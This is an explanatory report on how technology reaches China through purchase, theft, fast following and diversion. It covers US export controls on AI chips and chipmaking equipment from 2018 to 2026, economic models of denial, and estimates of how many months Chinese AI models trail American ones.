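# Technology transfer to China by purchase, theft and fast following, and the effect of export controls and university practice on the US–China capability gap

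## How technology reaches China and which rules restrict it

Technology transfer is the movement of equipment, designs or know-how to those who lack them. China has relied on it to narrow the gap with the United States in many industries. Since 2018 the US government has tried to restrict it, especially in advanced semiconductors, where the restrictions cover the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and the machines that make those processors. Supporters of the restrictions argue that denying access slows Chinese development. Critics argue that it mostly redirects that development toward Chinese substitutes and suppliers in other countries.

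In 2014 the Chinese government adopted a plan for its semiconductor industry to lead the world at every stage of production by 2030. US policy at the time allowed much of the semiconductor trade with China. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). These figures exclude sales through third countries.

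### Purchase, theft and fast following

Technology reaches China by three broad routes. Purchase here means any lawful acquisition, whether by import, licence, investment, joint venture, rental or hiring. Theft is taking protected technology without the owner's consent. Fast following is reproducing a result soon after someone else has shown it can be done, mostly from public information. It is rarely possible to tell from a finished Chinese product which route its makers took, and several cases that look alike from outside involved different routes.

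When a company licenses a design to a Chinese partner, it consents to the transfer and collects a fee, so the transfer is a legal purchase even if the company's government later regrets it. In 2016, the American chip designer AMD adapted its processor architecture for a joint venture with Chinese firms that Washington has since blacklisted. A Chinese firm that hires an engineer from a competitor is also legally buying skill. If the engineer brings along the former employer's files, copying them is theft, whatever the employment contract allows. Buying a product on the open market and taking it apart to learn how it works is fast following, as is building something from a published method. American trade-secret law permits such reverse engineering, although a patent can still bar the sale of the resulting copy.

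Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or place for which it had no licence, and it does not fit the categories of purchase, theft or fast following. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution on the US blacklist. It paid about $213 million in penalties. The software was not stolen, but Cadence broke the law by delivering it. Smuggling AI chips is also diversion.

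Pressure from the Chinese government can make it unclear whether a foreign firm has freely consented to a deal. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese policies that require foreign firms in strategic sectors to work with a partner tied to the government, and that attach conditions to merger approvals. When Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, Chinese regulators required it to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Such deals are lawful and count as licit purchase, but the seller might not have agreed to the same terms in a free market.

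The routes also differ in whether they transfer goods, documents or tacit knowledge. Goods are easy to move but hard to learn from. A chip works on arrival, but its owner learns little from it about how to make another. Documents, including design files, software and process recipes, are easy to copy, but they help only an organisation with absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use technology from outside. Tacit knowledge is know-how that experienced people and organisations hold and that documents do not convey, such as what to adjust when the share of working chips on a wafer suddenly drops. It moves with people and is learned through training and long practice.

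American law treats goods, documents and people's help differently. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted AI chips and chipmaking machines as goods, and the related software and technical data as documents. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also required a licence for "support" that Americans give to the development or production of advanced chips in China. Earlier controls on what Americans do abroad generally applied only to people who knew that their work served a prohibited end, such as a missile programme. The new requirement applies even when the American cannot tell what the chips are for, which the bureau reasoned was hard to find out because of China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry. An American engineer at a Chinese chip factory may therefore need a licence even if no machine is exported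 and no secret is disclosed.

Know-how can still reach China through channels that the controls leave open. The 2022 rule exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirement for AI chips. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed research and development, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the parts of the semiconductor supply chain still open to China.

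### The supply chain for AI chips

American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading AI chips, using software largely from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs the rival Ascend series.

A factory then prints the design on silicon. It needs lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern with light, and other machines that deposit, etch and measure very thin layers of material. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which leading factories use for the finest patterns. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell the older deep ultraviolet machines. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, found that the United States, the European Union and Japan accounted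 for most exports of chipmaking equipment of all kinds in 2023 and that China exported very little.

Fabrication centres on Taiwan, where TSMC makes processors for Nvidia and most other leading designers. Samsung of South Korea competes with it, and SMIC is China's largest contract manufacturer. China's position depends heavily on the generation of chip, which the industry labels in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. China has about half of world capacity in mature chips, generally those at 28 nanometres and above that go into cars and household electronics, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. AI chips are made with advanced processes, which Chinese factories have to run without extreme ultraviolet machines.

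A fast processor sits idle unless data reach it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, supplies data at the speed the processor needs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, while ChangXin Memory Technologies leads the Chinese effort. Some experts regard HBM as the main chokepoint for Chinese production of advanced chips, including Huawei's. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a common base. TSMC leads in packaging too, but China can use packaging to partly make up for its limits in fabrication, because a designer can combine several less advanced chips into one unit.

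The last step is the data centre, where operators connect thousands of packaged chips into a single installation. Customers can use its computing power (or compute) remotely, so a company in Shenzhen can rent time on processors in Malaysia without importing anything. For several years, rules on the shipment of goods did not cover such contracts.

### How an American export control works

An export control is a licence requirement and only sometimes amounts to a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and anyone who wants to ship one to a covered destination has to apply for permission. The outcome depends on the review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. The government can therefore loosen a control by changing the review policy, without removing anything from the list. In January 2026, the bureau's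 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.

The list uses performance thresholds for AI chips. The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800 (990 × 16), below the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review. A second ceiling limits the speed at which a chip can exchange data with its memory to 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 reaches about 4,800.

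Chipmakers can design products to fall just below any such threshold. After the 2022 rule restricted Nvidia's A100, the company sold China the A800, a version whose link to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In 2023 the bureau switched to thresholds based on total processing performance and performance density, which relates processing power to chip area, so slowing the link no longer avoided the restrictions. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which had less processing power but kept fast memory. In 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, but within months it approved sales on condition that it receive 15% of the proceeds.

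Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names organisations to which the sale or transfer of American technology requires a licence, which the Commerce Department may refuse if the deal would harm national security or foreign policy (Commerce Department, 2019). A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covered Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories. Its stated ground was an indictment accusing Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran, not any theft of technology.

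Listing a company does not always stop trade with it. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the bureau reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, both on the list. A listing also covers only the organisations it names. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei reportedly moved research teams and design capabilities into Honor. The bureau never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. A rule of 30 September 2025 extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but the government suspended it within six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

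Export controls can also depend on how an item will be used. The 2022 rule restricted items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chips bound for data centres, in any country, that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The foreign direct product rule applies all these requirements to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without it, the requirements would have limited effect, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the most advanced chips. In 2020 the bureau extended the rule to any firm that used American tools to make chips for Huawei. Advanced factories everywhere use such tools, so Huawei lost its normal access to TSMC. A related rule, the *de minimis* rule, covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled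 American content.

The United States can apply its controls to foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule, but it also relies on allies to adopt their own. Since 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body of 42 countries, has coordinated controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members include Russia, and agreement on new items has become difficult. The United States turned to direct negotiation instead, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan placed their own controls on certain chipmaking machines. The three countries' rules still differ. On 2 April 2026 Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill to tighten American controls on chipmaking equipment and align allied controls with them (FDD, *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race*, 2026).

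### The rules from 2018 to 2026

The main measures came in this order.

| Date | Measure | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | Export Control Reform Act becomes law | Provides the legal basis for the bureau's main powers | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei listing takes effect (publication 21 May) | Licence for all items under US export rules, with a presumption of denial | Bureau of Industry and Security |
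| 19 May 2020 | Publication of the wider foreign direct product rule | Reaches foreign factories that make chips for Huawei | Congressional Research Service |
| 7 October 2022 | First China-wide rule on AI chips and chipmaking equipment; further parts take effect on 12 and 21 October | Performance thresholds, controls on equipment and on Americans' support | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 November 2023 | October 2023 chip rule takes effect (publication 25 October) | New thresholds, more countries, a test of where the parent company has its headquarters | Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) |
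| 5 December 2024 | Publication of two further rules | Controls on HBM and more equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2025 | Publication of the AI diffusion rule | Worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries; never enforced | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule takes effect | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
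| 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule takes effect | Licences for five third countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |

A rule can be announced, published and brought into force on different dates. *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a client note from the law firm Covington, reports that the Commerce Department announced the 2023 rules on 17 October, eight days before it published them and a month before they took effect. Buyers can use the time before a rule takes effect. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had come into force too abruptly, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile components.

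The diffusion rule would have extended the controls furthest. The Bureau of Industry and Security meant it to govern the worldwide spread of large chip clusters and the most advanced AI models. It exempted the United States and 18 partner countries, limited the computing power that most other countries could import, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally repeal it until the remote access rule of November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), some of the diffusion rule survives, notably the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, but the control on exporting the trained parameters of AI models does not.

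The H200 rule followed President Trump's decision, announced in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell the chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Exporters must certify that American customers will face no delays and that total shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. The easier review covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a subsidiary in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

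Ten months later, in November 2026, the government issued a rule covering such third countries. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it treats as having a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also closes most of the rental channel. Its aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get round limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

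The data-centre licence applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster for frontier AI training. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover systems that recommend products or posts to users.

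### Estimating the effect of a rule

Comparing trade figures from before and after a rule is not enough to measure its effect, because sales would have changed anyway. Economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose monthly US exports to China of a controlled machine fall from $100 million to $80 million after a rule, while exports of an uncontrolled machine rise from $100 million to $110 million. The estimated effect is −20 − 10 = −30, a loss of $30 million a month. This estimate is valid only if sales of both machines would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

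Export controls can violate that assumption. If Chinese buyers stockpile the controlled machine before the rule takes effect, the starting figure of 100 is too high and the estimate overstates the lasting loss. If they switch to the uncontrolled machine afterwards, the rule itself raises purchases in the comparison group, and the estimate again overstates the loss.

Coarse data can also make the effect of controls look smaller than it was. Bonnet and colleagues applied the method to monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024, sorted into 32 customs categories. The October 2022 rule affected 11 of their 13 chip categories but restricted only the most advanced chips within them, so sales of unrestricted chips can hide part of the effect. The study also misdates the HBM controls and the 140 Entity List additions to November 2023. Both came in December 2024, after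 the study's data end, so they cannot explain any change it measured.

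## Whether denying access slows a rival or redirects it

Supporters and critics of export controls mostly agree that denying China a technology raises its costs, but they disagree about how Chinese firms respond and how much a delay of several months matters.

### The case that denial costs time

Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary when the October 2022 rule took effect, said in 2024 that the controls were working and that China's technology was years behind America's (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) examine in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*.

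The case that export controls slow China rests on compute, which FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) calls China's "binding constraint". It reports that Chinese founders blame the controls, more than a lack of money or engineers, for holding them back. Others think that better methods can make up for missing chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them". Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals.

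DeepSeek, however, had plenty of foreign chips. It bought a large number just before the controls took hold, and its real costs were probably nearer $1.6 billion than the $6 million first reported, according to *Why America Wins* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects compute to decide the contest. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how a laboratory would fare without foreign chips.

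Supporters also argue that China's substitutes are too poor and too few to fill the gap. According to a 2026 commentary from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is about a third of TSMC's. FDD adds that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, which makes it hard to build the large, uniform clusters that training needs.

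Costs and yields usually improve with practice, so the handicap these figures show is temporary unless something stops Chinese factories from learning. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by controls lasts long. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws a similar warning from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and according to the study, China is better at getting round controls than the Soviet Union was.

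Even a temporary chip shortage matters if it comes at a critical time. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to begin speeding up AI research sharply in 2027 and 2028. If so, a country short of chips in those years could not catch up by having plenty in 2032. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, it argues that national power depends on how widely an economy uses a technology, and it doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict.

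Compute would still matter if the contest were over using AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on the chips available to run them. China could build a model as good as the best American one but, with fewer chips, run far fewer copies. This is a better argument for denying China chips than the finish-line argument, because it does not depend on a forecast of when AI research will accelerate.

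### The case that denial redirects development

Liu, Liu and colleagues quote two people who argue that export controls can spur rivals to develop their own technology. René Haas, the head of the chip-design company Arm, said that controls can force "other ecosystems to grow up", and the analyst Dan Wang concluded that "American restrictions have accelerated China's innovation drive". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a similar case. The Internet Governance Project endorses his argument, while noting that it suits his company's interests, and says Congress is "throwing obstacles at trailing China rather than running faster".

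A Chinese factory that can buy the best foreign etching machine has little reason to try an inferior domestic one. Once export controls block that purchase, the domestic supplier gains revenue and, more importantly, the chance to find its machine's faults on a working production line.

Beijing might have created that protected market anyway. Chris Miller, author of the industry history *Chip War*, told Time that the Chinese government wants to force its technology companies "to buy domestic chips". In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks, "has giving China our advanced technology ever worked before?" He argues that China would use American chips while developing its own. FDD expects that, if Washington lifted the controls, Chinese firms would stockpile American parts, take them apart and learn from the vendors.

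This reply explains the government's goals better than it explains factories' purchases. The Asia Society commentary itself argues that controls "forced Chinese firms to adopt inferior alternatives", which means the controls brought customers to domestic suppliers. It is hard to argue that those suppliers gained nothing, though supporters of the controls can still argue that the buyers lost more.

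Critics add that lost sales weaken the American seller. Lawfare points out that companies spend more on research when they can sell the results in a larger market, so a smaller market may slow the leader as well as the follower. The evidence for this is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. When chips are scarce, a seller can also limit its loss by finding another buyer for the chips it does not send to China.

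The critics' last argument is that denying access weakens American leverage. A supplier can threaten to cut off only a customer who still depends on it, and each use of the threat encourages the customer to end that dependence. FDD replies that the United States never had much leverage to lose: "Beijing will not let Washington convert market access into leverage." If China was going to end its dependence anyway, the United States loses little by acting early.

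American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recommends treating export controls as a way to slow China rather than stop it, because smuggling, inconsistent rules among allies and Chinese adaptation weaken the controls over time.

### Why followers spend less than leaders

A leader pays to test approaches that fail as well as the one that works. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $100 million to test. A leader that tries them in random order will test 5.5 on average and spend $550 million. A follower that learns which one worked pays $100 million for a single test, plus the cost of working out the details.

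How much a follower saves by knowing that something works depends on its absorptive capacity, its ability to use other people's research. A team can often tell from a short technical report which choice mattered, but only if it has trained large models itself. Research spending therefore produces both new results and the ability to use other people's. Denying access can reduce both by taking away equipment engineers would have learned on, or increase both by pushing firms into research they would otherwise have skipped. Knowing that something works saves a follower less in chipmaking than in software because much of what chipmakers know is tacit.

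In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances each month by the progress from its own research plus a fixed fraction of its distance to the leader, which represents copying. In Gan's illustrative example, the fraction is about 0.106, the follower starts six months behind, and copying supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stopped completely, copying alone would halve the gap about every six and a half months (ln 2 / 0.106) but never close it. With the follower's own research included, catching up takes 12 months, twice the initial lag.

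In another of Gan's cases, the follower has as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months. In the model, a shortage of compute therefore delays the follower substantially, even though most of its early progress comes from copying. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the example illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate China's position.

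Scarcity also changes the direction of research, because when an input becomes expensive or unavailable, the reward rises for anyone who can replace it or use less of it. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that after a 2007 US rule restricted certain goods with military uses, Chinese importers of those goods raised their research spending by 49% relative to importers of similar goods that the US government had dropped from its draft list. Yet their total purchases of the restricted goods from all countries fell by more than half, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss.

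AI chips complicate this pattern because they are also research tools. A ban gives Chinese chip designers more customers, but it limits how many experiments Chinese AI laboratories can run. The laboratories may then look for methods that need less compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research moved towards model compression and more efficient ways of adapting and running models after the 2022 controls.

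Around major US policy events, developers also made more copies of Chinese-associated language-model software projects to build on. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American-associated projects. Jin and colleagues treat these results as associations. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and the surge of interest that followed could account for part of the change.

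### Economic models of denial

Several recent models describe when a powerful country gains by withholding goods. They differ mainly in whether the gain is influence over others, national income or a stronger position in a conflict.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026, first circulated in 2024) defines a dominant country's power over a customer as the difference between what the customer earns with access to the dominant country's inputs and what it earns without them. A customer that foresees the threat of losing access can subsidise a domestic alternative, even an inefficient one. If every country does so, the world loses much of the benefit of trade. The dominant country may therefore gain by credibly limiting its own use of threats, because its customers then have less reason to replace its inputs.

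Power in this model rises steeply as a supplier approaches complete control. Suppose a buyer spends a share w of its budget for some input on the dominant supplier's version, and the elasticity of substitution between versions is 3. Under a standard demand formula, losing that supplier multiplies the buyer's costs for the input by 1/√(1 − w). At a share of 95%, costs rise to 4.5 times their original level, and at 85% they rise to 2.6 times. The elasticity is illustrative, but the result shows why critics worry about even modest Chinese substitutes, since a small alternative supply removes much of the threat. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power rests largely on financial services, so their numbers do not directly measure leverage over chips.

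*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a second paper by the same team, applies more closely to the dispute over AI chips. It models two great powers that trade with each other and compete for influence over other countries. Selling advanced chips to China earns the United States a profit, but it also helps Chinese firms make AI products that give other countries an alternative to American ones. In the model, restricting sales is the better policy when third countries regard the two powers' products as close substitutes, and trade is better when the products do different jobs. Whether to sell Nvidia chips to China therefore depends partly on how readily a customer in Brazil or Indonesia would replace an American AI service with a Chinese one.

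Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman consider only American income. They call a policy that lowers foreign productivity "sabotage" and find that partly effective sabotage is the worst choice, because Americans pay more if a control makes Chinese producers less efficient but leaves them the cheapest source. For a small effect, the proportional loss of real income is about ln(z) times the share of spending on the affected goods, where z is the factor by which the foreign labour needed per unit of output rises. If that labour rises by 20% for goods that make up 1% of spending, real income falls by about 0.18%.

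A control that destroys the foreign industry instead moves production to the United States, raises American wages relative to foreign ones, and makes other imports cheaper. For semiconductors, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman calculate that sabotage would raise US real income if it were complete but lower it if it were partial. Their model leaves out learning over time and any response by the foreign country. The result cannot settle the dispute, because critics base their case on China's response, but it shows why a partly effective control may lower real income in the country that imposes it.

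Kooi (2024) concludes in *Power and Resilience* that trade barriers should be low in peace and high in conflict, which counts against denying access early. In Kooi's model, two countries bargain under the threat of conflict, and each will concede more the more it would lose if bargaining failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's welfare is 100 in peace with open trade and 70 in a conflict that ends that trade. China would concede up to 30 to keep the peace. If earlier controls had already led it to build substitutes, its welfare might be 95 in peace and 80 in conflict, and it would concede at most 15. Supporters of early denial can object that AI chips bought by China in peacetime will keep working in its data centres after a conflict begins.

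In Becko and O'Connor's (2024) model, as Liu, Liu and colleagues summarise it, governments choose peacetime industrial and trade policy based on how it will affect their leverage in later conflicts. Liu, Liu and colleagues add that such a strategy has to account for the target's incentive to innovate, which can reduce the leverage before anyone uses it.

### How long a lag a compute deficit produces

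A short formula translates a shortage of compute into months. Let the leader's effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, grow by a factor g each year. Let the follower always have a share s of the leader's amount. The follower today is where the leader was L years ago, and since then the leader has grown by a factor of g^L. Hence g^L = 1/s, and taking logarithms gives

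L = ln(1/s) / ln(g).

If the leader's compute grows 12-fold a year, a follower with an eighth as much compute is about 10 months behind (ln 8 / ln 12 = 0.84 years). If it grows 4-fold a year, the lag is 18 months (ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5 years). Faster growth shortens the lag because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently, but the leader still has eight times as much compute.

These inputs are illustrative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, for a combined factor of 10 to 30. A factor of 4 would therefore require a marked slowdown.

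If copying cuts the compute that the follower needs for a given capability to a third, the follower's effective share rises from 1/8 to 3/8. With a growth factor of 12, the lag falls to 0.98 / 2.48 = 0.39 years, or about 5 months. A control that halves the follower's compute adds ln(2) / ln(12) years, or 3.3 months, whatever share the follower started with. In this example, copying saves the follower more time than the control adds. A government that restricts chips but not the copying of models may therefore see little change in the lag.

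The formula assumes that growth and share are constant, that capability depends only on effective compute, and that copying is instantaneous. If the saving from copying were large enough, the formula would put the follower ahead of the leader, which is impossible if the follower can only copy what the leader has already made.

Another assumption is that both countries devote the same fraction of their compute to their best model. The AI Futures Project expects China to concentrate its chips more than the United States does. It puts US compute at five times China's, which gives a lag of about 8 months at a growth factor of 12. But in its scenario a single Chinese project uses 10% of the world's compute and the leading American project uses 15 to 20%. Those shares give a lag of only two to three months, somewhat less than the group's forecast of three to six. Alexander equates a tenfold compute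 advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies a growth factor between about 3 and 10.

The formula also assumes that both countries get the same algorithms at the same time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some important methods bring much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones, so a follower with fewer chips may benefit less from the same methods. In the extreme case where new methods did not help the follower at all, only the fivefold growth in raw compute would count, and a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute would lag by more than 15 months.

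Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips also slows the discovery of new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past techniques researchers could have found under various limits on compute. It concluded that limits alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically, and that US hardware controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. The AI Futures Project holds that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster when compute stays fixed. The historical record probably understates how much compute discovery requires, because researchers may have used far more compute to find a technique than the finished technique needed.

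### What China would have done without the controls

Those who say export controls slow China and those who say they redirect it both compare present-day China with a China that never faced the controls, which nobody can observe. Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency makes the comparison harder because it began before the main US semiconductor controls, which came after 2019. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund has financed domestic factories, equipment makers and designers since 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for breakthroughs in core chips and domestic capability in advanced packaging.

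FDD concludes from these dates that the controls did not cause the drive. The controls did not start it, but they could still have strengthened it. Domestic suppliers had less than 15% of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls and 35% in 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project. The controls' effect is the difference between 35% and the share domestic suppliers would have reached through existing programmes alone, which would be 15 points if that share were 20% and zero if it were 35%. A difference-in-differences comparison can narrow the range of possible effects.

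The same uncertainty weakens claims that denial has worked. A Chinese programme that misses its targets after 2022 may have set them too high, or it may have suffered from waste and fraud, to which the Asia Society commentary describes billions of dollars being lost. Washington also chose which fields to restrict based on what China was doing. If it restricts the fields in which China is advancing fastest, those fields may continue to outpace others afterwards, and a simple comparison with unrestricted fields would make the controls appear to have sped them up.

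### Observations that would favour each claim

Four kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and each has a weakness.

| Evidence | Would favour slowing | Would favour redirection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | Purchases of restricted goods fall and other countries' sales do not replace them | Other foreign suppliers fill most of the gap | Stockpiling before a rule; smuggling that customs data miss |
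| Domestic innovation | Makers of restricted goods improve no faster than makers of similar unrestricted goods | Makers of restricted goods improve faster and win customers | Subsidies can raise patent counts without better products |
| Chip output | Output of working advanced chips stays below its earlier path | Output and yields rise above that path | Factory capacity is easier to count than working chips |
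| Model lag | The lag grows as older foreign chips wear out | The lag holds or shrinks although China's share of compute falls | Copying can hide a shortage of chips |

Imports and chip output are most informative together. If China loses a million imported chips and makes an extra 300,000 of equal quality, denial has both slowed and redirected its development, and the net loss is 700,000 chips. The lag between models is harder to interpret because it also depends on how fast the leader's compute grows. If China has an eighth of the leader's compute, the lag would increase by eight months if the leader's growth slowed from 12-fold to 4-fold a year, even with no change in the controls.

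Supporters and critics of export controls both expect imports to fall first and Chinese production to rise later, so neither early shortages nor later growth in Chinese output would show which side is right. The AI Futures Project gives dates that can be tested. It expects significant Chinese production of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly and extends them to key equipment and components.

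## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

Chinese AI models released in 2026 trail the best American ones by about six weeks to eight months, depending on the measurement. Most of this range comes from differences between the tests, and some from how analysts convert test scores into time.

### Turning a score into a lag

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which evaluators score AI models. To turn a Chinese model's score into a lag, an analyst counts the months from the date an American model first scored at least as high to the Chinese model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes the lag as D − T, where D is the trailing model's release date and T is the date a leading model first reached its score.

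The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first American model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

That figure is imprecise. Epoch's 95% range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the first American model to match it would be GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would exceed eight months. At the high end, no American model in the index had yet scored as high, so there would be no lag. According to Globaia, a website that charts the data, Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points.

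Developers release models weeks or months apart, so scores rise in steps and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), therefore compares each Chinese model with the American models that score just above and just below it. Counting from the higher-scoring model's release gives the shortest plausible lag, and counting from the lower-scoring model's release gives the longest. Another method fits a trend line to each country's models and compares the lines. This smooths out the steps but can hide a breakthrough. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the two methods gave about 1.5 and 2.9 months on the same index.

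These lags all measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have since reached. Chinese models can take much longer to reach the current American level, especially if American models have just made a large advance. On Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it.

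### What the evaluators found

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. The longest lag probably dates from early in that period. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months.

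Epoch's more recent figure is an average lag of four months since January 2026. It compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries.

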